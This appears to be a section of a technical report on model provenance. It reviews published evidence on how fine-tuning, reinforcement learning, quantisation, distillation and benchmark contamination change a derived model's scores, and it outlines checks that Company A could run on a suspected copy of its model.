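Instruction tuning lowered scores by 12.66% on average, and preference optimisation by 2.71%, in a controlled run that used the same amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate for both. Reinforcement learning lowered scores by about 4% in a smaller trial on three mid-sized models. Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw no systematic difference between supervised and reinforcement learning in their reasoning models. The controlled run is better evidence of the training method's effect, because differences in data could easily have hidden that effect among the published models.

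However, the 12.66% average includes measures of style and conduct, some of which changed by much more, so it is not the loss to expect on MMLU or HellaSwag. After instruction tuning on legal data, Gemma's answers became 39.3% less wordy, and its willingness to attempt incomplete tasks fell by 54.9%. Scores on tests closer to the general benchmarks changed less. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, Llama models lost 6.3% and Gemma models 1.9%. For a model that starts at 80%, those losses would be about 5 points and 1.5 points. On a group of tests covering facts, maths and code, Llama lost 4.3% and Gemma 11.3%, mostly in maths and code, while Qwen's scores stayed stable.

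These figures are averages over model sizes, and the HellaSwag evaluation used only 1,000 questions, so they are only a rough guide to any single model. They still suggest comparing a suspect with other descendants of the same family where possible. Thede and colleagues found clear differences between families but no consistent effect of size, except that smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources.

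In their best-known example, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test after training on legal data, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. A tester who looked only at English knowledge questions would have concluded that the training had changed almost nothing.

Preference optimisation can also win back some of what instruction tuning took away. In the legal experiments, Llama's loss on instruction-following tests shrank from 13.5% after instruction tuning to 1.7% after preference optimisation. The stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, show a milder version of this. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports its scores on three general-knowledge benchmarks:

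| Stage | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Third benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 36.0% | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| After preference optimisation | 40.2% | 16.1% | 63.5% |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | 41.0% | 16.1% | 64.0% |

Preference optimisation raised two scores and lowered the other by 1.8 points. Reinforcement learning then changed all three by less than a point each. A tester comparing this model's final release with its instruction-tuned checkpoint would find one small drop and two gains.

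### Why older experiments found larger losses

Anyone who looks up "catastrophic forgetting", the usual name for severe losses of this kind, will find much larger drops in the older literature. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five narrow writing tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining and writing headlines. While a model learned one task, it saw no data from the others. The scores before the first task and after the last were:

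| Model | MMLU | Change | Six reasoning tests, including HellaSwag and PIQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 29.4% → 24.8% | −4.6 | 52.8% → 47.8% | −5.0 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1% → 25.6% | −7.5 | 59.2% → 49.2% | −9.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3% → 24.1% | −13.2 | 58.7% → 40.4% | −18.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.3% → 29.9% | −9.4 | 60.1% → 53.7% | −6.4 |

The point drops in the table are safer to use than the drop of about 10% on MMLU that people often quote from this study. The paper's own measure is a relative loss averaged over all five stages, so its 18.4% for BLOOMZ is neither the final loss nor a number of points.

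Three of the four models ended at about 25% on MMLU, the score that guessing would give, so the test could not have measured further damage. This floor also weakens the paper's finding that larger models forget more, because the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ started at 27.2% and could lose only about two points before reaching chance. But the larger model also lost more on the reasoning tests, and the floor explains less of that difference.

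Luo and colleagues also conclude that general instruction tuning protects a model against later losses. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, did hold up better than LLaMA, but BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM did, partly because its starting score was higher.

Modern pipelines are gentler in several ways. Luo and colleagues trained on each task's data three times, at a learning rate of 0.00002, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. CapTrack's instruction tuning used one pass at a twentieth of that rate, and half of its examples were general. Professional developers also choose broad mixtures of training data and check general benchmarks before they release a model. Harmon and colleagues rate the forgetting in nine of the ten earlier studies they list as medium or high, but they found far less in the widely used models they tested.

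The older results are still relevant to provenance because a suspect's maker may have trained it carelessly on one narrow task, much as Luo and colleagues did on purpose. In that case, the older results are the better comparison.

### Quantised models

A tester can often rule quantisation in or out quickly, because careful quantisation lowers scores so little. Developers normally store weights as 16-bit numbers, and reducing them to 8 bits loses almost no accuracy. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) found that LFM2.5-8B-A1B went from 55.9% to 55.7% on MMLU, well within sampling error. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit methods mostly stayed within 2.5% of the original accuracy across several models and tasks.

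At 4 bits, MMLU usually falls by one to three points, and HellaSwag and PIQA fall by less. *Recurrent Residual Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82.6% to 80.2% on MMLU, from 85.3% to 84.3% on HellaSwag, and from 83.7% to 83.5% on PIQA. *Every Expert Counts* (2026) compared a 4-bit model's answers with the original model's on each question. HellaSwag fell by 0.71 points, a difference too consistent to be chance, and PIQA did not measurably change.

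The quantization method matters more as the number of bits falls. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.4% on MMLU at 16 bits, 61.4% at 4, 49.1% at 3 and 24.2% at 2. The 3-bit version lost 14.3 points, nearly all of Company A's drop, without any further training. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested three popular 3-bit formats on the Instruct version of the same model and found losses of only 1.2 to 4.2 points. Those formats also store scaling information, which brings them to about 3.5 bits per weight. Kurt's HellaSwag scores changed by about a point at most, and two of the three rose.

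A quantisation method that suits a model poorly can also lower its scores at higher precision. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that AWQ, a common method, lowered Gemma3-27B's scores by around 20% on two harder benchmarks, while another method, GPTQ, lowered them less. If a suspect is available only in quantised form, the tester should quantise the base in the same way before comparing them, so that any remaining drop must have another cause.

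### Ordinary fine-tunes and unrelated models

There appears to be no published survey of how much ordinary fine-tunes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, gain or lose on general benchmarks. The 31 comparisons by Harmon and colleagues are the nearest substitute, but they cover prominent releases, mostly by well-resourced teams, and hobbyists' models probably vary more.

Company A can partly fill this gap itself. Many public models are published with the name of their base, so A can find a dozen or two built on its own model and test them under the same conditions as the suspect. If two of twenty have lost fifteen points or more, the suspect's drop is unusual but has precedents. If none has, A should look harder for a measurement error or for evidence that the suspect came from a different base.

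A should also test some unrelated models, because they may score as close to the base model as a derived model does. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists scores for a dozen pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scores 81.5% on HellaSwag, and ten of the other eleven are within four points of it. A score two points below Llama's would therefore be as normal for an unrelated model as for one derived from Llama.

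MMLU separates the models better. On its social-science subjects, Llama scores 75.5% and the others range from 60.8% to 84.8%. But the lowest score is 14.7 points below Llama's, so competing models can differ by about as much as Company A's base and its suspect.

### Placing a drop of 2, 8 or 20 points

A two-point drop is ordinary. Code training or 4-bit quantisation can produce it, and on a sample of 1,000 questions it may be noise.

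A drop of eight points is uncommon, since 27 of the 31 published models did better. The most likely cause is training on a large amount of maths or code if professionals made the model, or careless training on a narrow task if an amateur did.

Among the 31 cases, only OpenMath2 shows a drop of twenty points from a single stage of training, though Qwen2.5 fell by about as much after two stages of maths training. Crude quantisation below 4 bits can also cause a drop this large. The tester should also recheck the prompt format and the scoring rule.

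Startup B's supposed "little more" training is hard to reconcile with a fifteen-point drop. All five models trained on small reasoning datasets improved their average scores. If B's model does come from A's, B probably trained it heavily on something narrow, trained it badly or quantised it aggressively, unless A's measurement is wrong. The table gives the usual results for each kind of change. Figures are in percentage points except where marked as a share of the base's score.

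| Change to the base model | Usual result on general tests | Largest loss among the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | Within 2.5% of the base's score | No large loss |
| 4-bit quantisation | 1 to 3 lost on MMLU, about 1 or less on HellaSwag and PIQA | About 20% of the base's score (Gemma3-27B with AWQ) |
| 3-bit quantisation | 1 to 4 lost on MMLU with popular formats | 14.3 on MMLU (Llama-3.1-8B) |
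| Merging with a distant relative | 1 to 10 lost | 9.9 (Qwen2.5 7B with its Coder version) |
| Further pretraining on code | 1 to 4 lost | 3.8 (Qwen2.5-Coder 14B) |
| Further pretraining on maths | 6.6 lost (one model) | 6.6 (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) |
| Instruction tuning of a general pretrained model | 1 to 3 gained | No average loss |
| Instruction tuning of a code model | 0 to 2 lost | 5.6 (Qwen2.5-Coder 3B) |
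| Further instruction tuning of a chat model on legal data | 2% to 6% of the base's score lost on HellaSwag and WinoGrande | 6.3% of the base's score (Llama average) |
| Preference optimisation of a chat model | 2% to 3% lost, averaged over all abilities | No figure for general tests alone |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 4 to 6 gained | 14.7 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct) |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, small data set | 1 to 4 gained | No average loss |
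| Reasoning training, large and broad data set | From 5 lost to 2 gained | 4.9 (OpenThinker 7B) |
| Reasoning training, large set of maths or code only | 9 to 25 lost | 24.6 (OpenMath2 8B) |
| Five narrow tasks in a row, 7-billion-parameter models of 2023 | 5 to 13 lost on MMLU | 13.2 on MMLU (LLaMA 7B) |

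## Finding out why the scores fell

Post-training can lower a score by damaging the base model's knowledge. It can also leave the knowledge intact but change how the model answers, so the test no longer detects that knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 14.7 points in its last stage of training, apparently mostly because its way of answering changed. Harmon and colleagues read its replies and found that it mainly failed to follow the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

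The difference matters to Company A because a suspect that has only changed its way of answering may still contain nearly all of the base model, while one with badly damaged abilities probably contains less of it. Many real score drops will have both causes, and their size also depends on the training method and the base model.

### Overwriting

A neural network uses the same weights for all its abilities. Each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples:

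$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$$

Here $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the new examples rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient for an old ability, the step changes the error on that ability by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\;g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The old ability improves along with the new one when the two gradients point in similar directions, and gets worse when they point in opposite directions. Training on the new examples alone doesn't correct this decline. The approximation holds only for small steps. Larger steps add a term that grows with the square of $\eta$, which usually raises the error on an ability the base model had already learned well.

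The learning rate can therefore decide whether the same data does much harm. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions at many learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per step). They then tested nine older abilities, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The two rows below come from the same data and the same method:

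| How the developer picks the settings | Gain on chemistry | Average loss on older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance of gain and loss | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Best chemistry score | 36.8 points | 8.5 points |

A developer who checked only the chemistry score would pick the second row, gaining 2.2 points there and losing 7.1 more points elsewhere. Choosing settings carefully doesn't always solve the problem. On US bar exam questions, the best balance still meant losing 9.9 points of older ability for a gain of 23.3. Holding the loss to two points limited the gain to 7.3.

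A lower learning rate doesn't always preserve benchmark scores better. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass through the data at the higher of two rates lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.2% to 54.3%. At a fifth of that rate, the score fell to 40.5%. MMLU-Pro also fell at the lower rate, from 61.8% to 58.6%, but a second pass raised it to 69.4%. Further training therefore reversed some of the decline, although the IFEval score hardly recovered.

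More training data means more steps and more chances to do damage, but the mix of examples matters too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. If a share $\lambda$ of the supervised training examples show the old behaviour, the ideal end point of training gives that behaviour probability $\lambda$, so training only on new examples would leave it with none. Real training usually stops long before that point, but the result helps explain why developers mix general examples into specialised data.

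### Low-rank updates

Many small developers train only a low-rank adapter, so that each original matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W=W_0+BA$$

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, $W_0$ has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This restricts the variety of changes training can make but not their size, so an adapter can still do a lot of harm.

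The evidence on how much forgetting low-rank tuning causes is mixed. *Finetune Once* (2025) describes it as effective against forgetting but weaker than full tuning in unfamiliar domains. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found very significant forgetting after standard low-rank tuning of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The forgetting fell more than sevenfold, with no loss of learning, when training mixed in a stand-in for the original training data and added a mild penalty for drifting from the base model. A tester therefore can't rule out a large drop in scores just because a suspect is known to be a low-rank fine-tune.

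Low-rank tuning leaves a trace that can help identify the base model. If the developer has merged a rank-16 adapter into the weights, subtracting the base's matrix from the suspect's leaves a matrix of rank 16 or less, apart from rounding. The difference between two unrelated models' matrices would normally have a higher rank.

### Measuring distance by behaviour

Among the published models, the size of the weight change was a poor predictor of how far scores fell. Joshi and colleagues measured weight change in several ways during training and found no noticeable difference between runs whose scores fell a lot and the other runs. KL divergence, which was used for the penalty in Composer 2's training, measures change in a model's behaviour instead.

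Suppose that after some prompt, the base gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 20%, and the derived model gives them 99% and 1%. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{derived})=0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.99}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01}\approx0.43$$

Swapping the two models gives about 0.18. The first figure is larger because the derived model has almost stopped using a word that the base used fairly often, and the measure penalises that heavily when the models are compared in the original order.

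"Cat" is still the most probable word in both models, so a test that counts only the most probable word would show no change. Conversely, if the base model gives two words 51% and 49% and the derived model gives them 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the most probable word has changed. On a multiple-choice exam, many near-ties like this could lower a score noticeably even though behaviour barely changed.

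*TMS* (2026) proves that if a model samples its answers, its average score differs from the base model's by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{derived}\,\|\,\text{base})}$ over the test's prompts. A drop of fifteen points therefore requires an average divergence of at least $0.15^2/2$, or about 0.011. That is far below both figures for the cat and dog example, so Company A can't infer from the drop alone that the suspect has diverged far from its base.

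### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

In supervised tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written, while in *on-policy* reinforcement learning it learns from answers it has just produced. Two studies in 2025 found that on-policy training damages older abilities much less than supervised tuning does.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised tuning or reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, nearly unchanged. Supervised tuning lowered them substantially, most after maths training.

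Their explanation is that a task usually has many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens those that the model already tends to give, while supervised tuning can pull it towards a distant style that is no more correct. They tested this with a small image classifier, which had to respond to an even digit with any even digit and to an odd digit with any odd one. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognising clothes, and checked which kinds of change predicted it:

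| Change relative to the original network | Share of the variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ derived) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(derived ‖ base) on the new task | 93% |
| Internal activity | 52% to 55% |
| Weights | 34% to 58% |

They also calculated which set of correct labels lay closest to the network's original behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. At least in this toy setting, then, distance from the original behaviour causes the forgetting, and supervised training is harmful only when its examples lie far from that behaviour. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

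Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity with their base's on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The two models were about equally good at the new task, but the one trained by reinforcement learning still resembled the base much more closely. It scored 0.94 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while the supervised model scored 0.56.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen chat models. They trained each model on one task, using supervised examples from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for the supervised runs. The table shows the average points lost on the other tasks, which included maths and two safety tests, and a negative figure is a gain.

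| Model | Training task | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU questions | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Number puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU questions | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Number puzzles | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain why the models kept their general benchmark scores. Supervised tuning lowered those scores much less when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

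*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) found a comparable gap in a model that processes images as well as text. Supervised tuning on a series of tasks lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the tasks at once still lowered the score by 14.3 points, so learning them one after another wasn't the only cause.

### Challenges to that account

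The link between divergence and forgetting is weaker outside the original experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models and tasks, equivalent to about 27% of the variation. In one case, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 but only 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting increased with divergence on one dataset but often decreased with it on another, though it had only six runs per model and task.

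Part of the gap between the two methods may come from poor settings for supervised tuning. Joshi and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment on MMLU questions, the case with the 38.5-point loss. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised tuning matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and did essentially no harm to the other abilities. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate, but their model didn't reach the same score on the new task.

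Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. With standard reinforcement learning, the models lost much of what they had learned from earlier tasks. A KL penalty didn't help. Developers normally compute that penalty on the new task's prompts, so it can't restrain changes on old prompts unless the two tasks are similar.

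A model can forget how to solve some problems even in the task it is being trained on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful answers from several reinforcement-learning runs and trained fresh copies of the starting models on them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, final success rates averaged 12.4 points below the model's best on each problem with the original order, and 4.3 points below with shuffling. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems that the model always or never solves, so the set of problems it learns from keeps changing. Mixing in earlier successful answers reduced the forgetting.

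Reinforcement learning with well-chosen settings is the less likely cause of a large drop in general benchmark scores. If startup B can show that it used nothing else, a fifteen-point drop needs another explanation, such as a measurement error or a different base model. Without B's training logs, A can't work out from the score which method B used.

### Knowledge that the test no longer reaches

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance without a matching loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting". In their experiments on artificial data, the first steps of training on a new task could disrupt how the model handled an old one without erasing its knowledge.

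Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how this can happen. They taught a small language model facts about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's home towns, employers and other details from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly recovered as this training continued, although the training data no longer included that group. Afterwards, recall slowly declined.

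Early in training, every new example pushed the model towards the second list. Because all the questions had a similar form, this also shifted the model's internal response to questions about the old people, and it gave answers from the second list instead. Subtracting this common shift removed the collapse entirely, leaving only the slow decline, which came from changes to individual facts.

OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaved similarly when it learned facts about invented people. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall of old facts never recovered without intervention. But most of the old knowledge was still in the model. Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost facts by removing the strongest direction of the change that training had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

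Company A could try the same edit if it can download the suspect's weights. The edit would make sense only if the suspect comes from A's base, since the difference between two unrelated sets of weights isn't a training update. The result also comes from one small model and concerns factual recall, so a failed attempt would prove little.

Other losses of access are easier to see. Harmon and colleagues describe code-trained models that, asked a simple question about a president, replied and then continued into program code, which sometimes contained the answer. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), maths training raised correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped using the required format, so a strict marking program could have scored the improvement as a loss.

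Thede and colleagues distinguish such failures by testing separately what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows a required format. For instance, they ask for answers to MMLU-Pro questions in a set structure and count how many replies a program can read. If a suspect's answers are correct but the program can't read them, the suspect has lost very little of its base model's knowledge.

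### Training on another model's replies

A common shortcut is to tune a model on another model's replies. In 2026, researchers measured how this affects the tuned model's existing abilities. They used low-rank adapters to train Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to everyday chat requests, then tested the tuned models on MMLU, instruction following and two sets of maths problems.

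Scores on MMLU and instruction following mostly held steady, but maths scores fell sharply for some pairs of models, and fell more on harder problems. An MMLU answer was a single token, while the maths problems needed long written reasoning, which a change of style can disrupt. But each test had only 200 questions, so a loss of several points on MMLU could have gone unnoticed.

Imitating a weaker model doesn't fully explain the losses, because Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the researchers tied the other model's style to a particular label in the system prompt, performance fell only when that label was present, so the training had not damaged the models in general.

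The researchers concluded that the models were reasoning badly in an unfamiliar style. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their maths with headings and typeset formulas, but stopped after training on replies from a small Llama model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives some theoretical support by showing, in a very simple classifier, that training on entirely correct examples can still cause forgetting if the model also learns the examples' style.

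The best evidence is that the ability came back easily. The researchers trained the weakened models on a small number of chat replies that the same models had written before the change. The replies weren't chosen for relevance to the maths tests, but training on them usually restored most of the lost performance. Starting a model's answer with the first part of its old answer also helped.

Recovery wasn't always complete. Giving one model up to 64 attempts at each problem narrowed the gap between it and its original version but didn't close it. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead of an adapter, a Qwen model recovered fully, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered only partly.

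Joshi and colleagues found the same division between kinds of test. Most of the losses they measured were in code, maths, instruction following and safety, where the model writes out a reply. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, which used fixed answer options, stayed comparatively stable. So if Company A scored its benchmarks from the probabilities of the options, in a format that suits both models, a change of style is a weak explanation for a fifteen-point drop. Overwriting, harsh quantisation or a different base model becomes more likely.

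### The base model's own history

Post-training damages some base models more easily than others. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) argues that extending pretraining too far makes a model harder to fine-tune. If so, a base with more pretraining could lose more points on benchmarks than one with less under the same post-training, even if it started with higher scores.

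How far scores fall also depends on the base model's pretraining data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models pretrained with a small amount of specialised data to models pretrained without it. When tuned on the same kind of data, the models that already had some in pretraining started closer to the target, needed less adjustment and lost less general knowledge. A suspect tuned on chemistry may therefore lose little general knowledge if its base was already pretrained on chemistry data.

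A larger model doesn't necessarily retain its old abilities better. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised tuning produced the same trade-off between new and old abilities in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

If Company A can guess roughly how B trained its model, such as by low-rank tuning on legal documents, it can train copies of its own base the same way at several learning rates. If none of the copies loses more than three points, that training is a poor explanation for a fifteen-point drop. If some lose fifteen, the drop is compatible with B's model being descended from A's.

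### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, and A should run each one on the base as well as the suspect.

1. **Change the prompt format.** Vary the chat template and the scoring rule. If the drop disappears in a valid setting, the knowledge has survived. Much of the base is probably still there, but a fingerprint that depends on the first word of a reply could still fail, because that word may be exactly what changed.
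2. **Add solved examples.** If these restore the score, the suspect had lost a habit of answering, not the knowledge. If they help only a little, both causes may be at work.
3. **Read the raw answers.** A sample of questions that the base got right and the suspect got wrong is the most informative. Refusals, stray code, unfinished reasoning and correct answers in the wrong form all point to lost access. Clear, well-formed answers that are simply wrong point to overwriting, or to a model that never had the knowledge.
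4. **Retrain briefly on the base's outputs.** A collects its base's replies to ordinary chat requests, trains a copy of the suspect on them for a short time, and repeats the tests. This requires the suspect's weights or a service that allows fine-tuning. The requests must not include benchmark questions, or the retraining could teach the answers.

If the fourth check restores the score, the ability was still in the suspect's weights. That alone doesn't show the ability came from A's base, since an unrelated model might also improve after seeing well-formed replies. A should give the same retraining to a few control models of similar strength.

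The 2026 experiments suggest that a model derived from A's base should improve at long-reasoning maths, because the base's replies are close to the model's own earlier style. An unrelated model may well get worse, because the replies come from a different model. The experiments didn't test whether this contrast can establish a model's origin, so a difference between the suspect and the controls would be a lead to follow up, not proof.

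If none of the four checks changes the score, the suspect has probably lost the knowledge or never had it. That result would fit either a heavily overwritten copy of A's base or a weaker model built from scratch, and more benchmark runs are unlikely to show which it is.

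## Checking whether the suspect was trained on the benchmarks

A benchmark drop can also be misleadingly small. If startup B's training data included MMLU questions (known as *contamination*), or thousands of similar ones, the suspect's MMLU score may have stayed level or risen while its other abilities got worse. Company A would then underestimate how far the suspect has moved from the base.

### Higher benchmark scores, lower scores elsewhere

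In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) further trained four small models on MMLU's auxiliary training set, which consists of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. The table shows the models' scores in per cent before and after this training. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and CoQA tests reading comprehension.

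| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | GSM8K | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24.0 → 35.8 | 38.7 → 37.3 | 70.6 → 68.4 | 2.1 → 0.1 | 30.4 → 0.2 |
| phi-1.5 1.3B | 42.9 → 46.1 | 48.0 → 47.8 | 76.5 → 76.5 | 28.5 → 10.2 | 31.6 → 10.9 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 26.5 → 43.1 | 49.4 → 47.3 | 74.8 → 71.2 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 55.0 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 43.0 → 51.6 | 55.3 → 49.5 | 70.8 → 69.6 | 13.0 → 2.4 | 25.9 → 0.0 |

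Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell by at most six points, but they collapsed on GSM8K and CoQA, where the model has to write its answer. LLaMA-2 could almost certainly still read, because its score on C3, a multiple-choice Chinese reading test, rose from 37.7% to 78.1%. It had probably stopped answering in the format CoQA requires.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained models on the training sets of all their benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PIQA. LLaMA-2 gained 9.2 points on MMLU, 8.3 on PIQA and 5.7 on HellaSwag. But the share of HumanEval programming problems it could solve within ten attempts fell from 26.8% to 8.5%, a drop that a tester running only the three general benchmarks would have missed.

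Ordinary instruction tuning reversed some of the damage. LLaMA-2's score for summarising news articles, which had fallen from 8.67 to 0.25, returned to 8.55. On HumanEval, though, the model still scored 7.9 points lower than a copy that had received only the instruction tuning.

This was an extreme case, since the training data contained nothing but benchmark questions. Newer experiments suggest that contamination needn't harm other abilities. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained low-rank adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's questions, with reasoning written by a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark:

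- On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on the half used in training and 87% on the other half. The related benchmark stayed at 28%, but guessing scores about 24% there, so it could hardly have fallen.
- On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the half used in training and 6.5 on the other. The related benchmark, ARC-Challenge, had plenty of room to fall from 50.1% and barely moved.
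- On short programming tasks, training on exact copies lowered HumanEval from 55.3% to 49.2%, which may be noise. Training on different versions of the same tasks raised it to 67.0%.

A suspect with an inflated score may therefore have lost a great deal elsewhere or almost nothing, and A has to measure which.

### Practising the format

Training a model on multiple-choice questions can raise its MMLU score even if none of the questions come from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. They compared 56 pretrained models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report mixing instruction data into pretraining. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored higher by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

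They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU, this meant three passes through the auxiliary training set that Zhou and colleagues had used. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. A similar experiment on 36 chat models reduced an MMLU gap from 6.3 points to 0.1.

The newer models might still have memorised test questions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed how they scored the benchmarks. They rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring without letters, as lettered questions in the style of MMLU, and scored MMLU by the cloze method:

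| Benchmark | Gap with cloze scoring | Gap with lettered scoring | Lettered gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

None of the gaps under two points was statistically significant. If the newer models had memorised HellaSwag's answers, they should have led under cloze scoring too. Their advantage seems to have come from skill at choosing a letter. The same skill probably explains much of the MMLU gain that Zhou and colleagues found, because their first experiment used no MMLU test questions.

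Company A can use both methods. Cloze scoring takes less compute. If the suspect matches the base on lettered MMLU but falls behind on cloze MMLU, practice with lettered questions may be raising its lettered score. If A has the weights, it can also train a copy of each model on the auxiliary set and compare the copies. It should choose the learning rate carefully, because several models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse at the standard rate and needed a tenth of it. Any provenance test should use the original suspect, since the extra training adds drift.

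### When the base is the contaminated model

Contamination can also make a drop in score exaggerate the loss of ability. Suppose A's base memorised some test questions in pretraining and B's post-training made the model forget them. The suspect's score falls, although the model has lost nothing useful. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that supervised tuning can lower a test score in this way. The experiments used one maths benchmark and models of at most 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

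Models can forget memorised questions during any long training on fresh data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that models forgot even examples repeated 144 times once they had trained on five times the data that a common scaling rule recommends for their size. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that contamination fades, but the effect of examples repeated 144 times was still significant after the same amount of further training. Typical post-training is far shorter, so answers the base model memorised may well survive in a derived model.

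*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a direct way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark. The tester shows a pretrained model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. Some models then write out the next questions in the test set. The paper counts a match only if the question, all its options and the correct answer appear together, and none of them was in the prompt.

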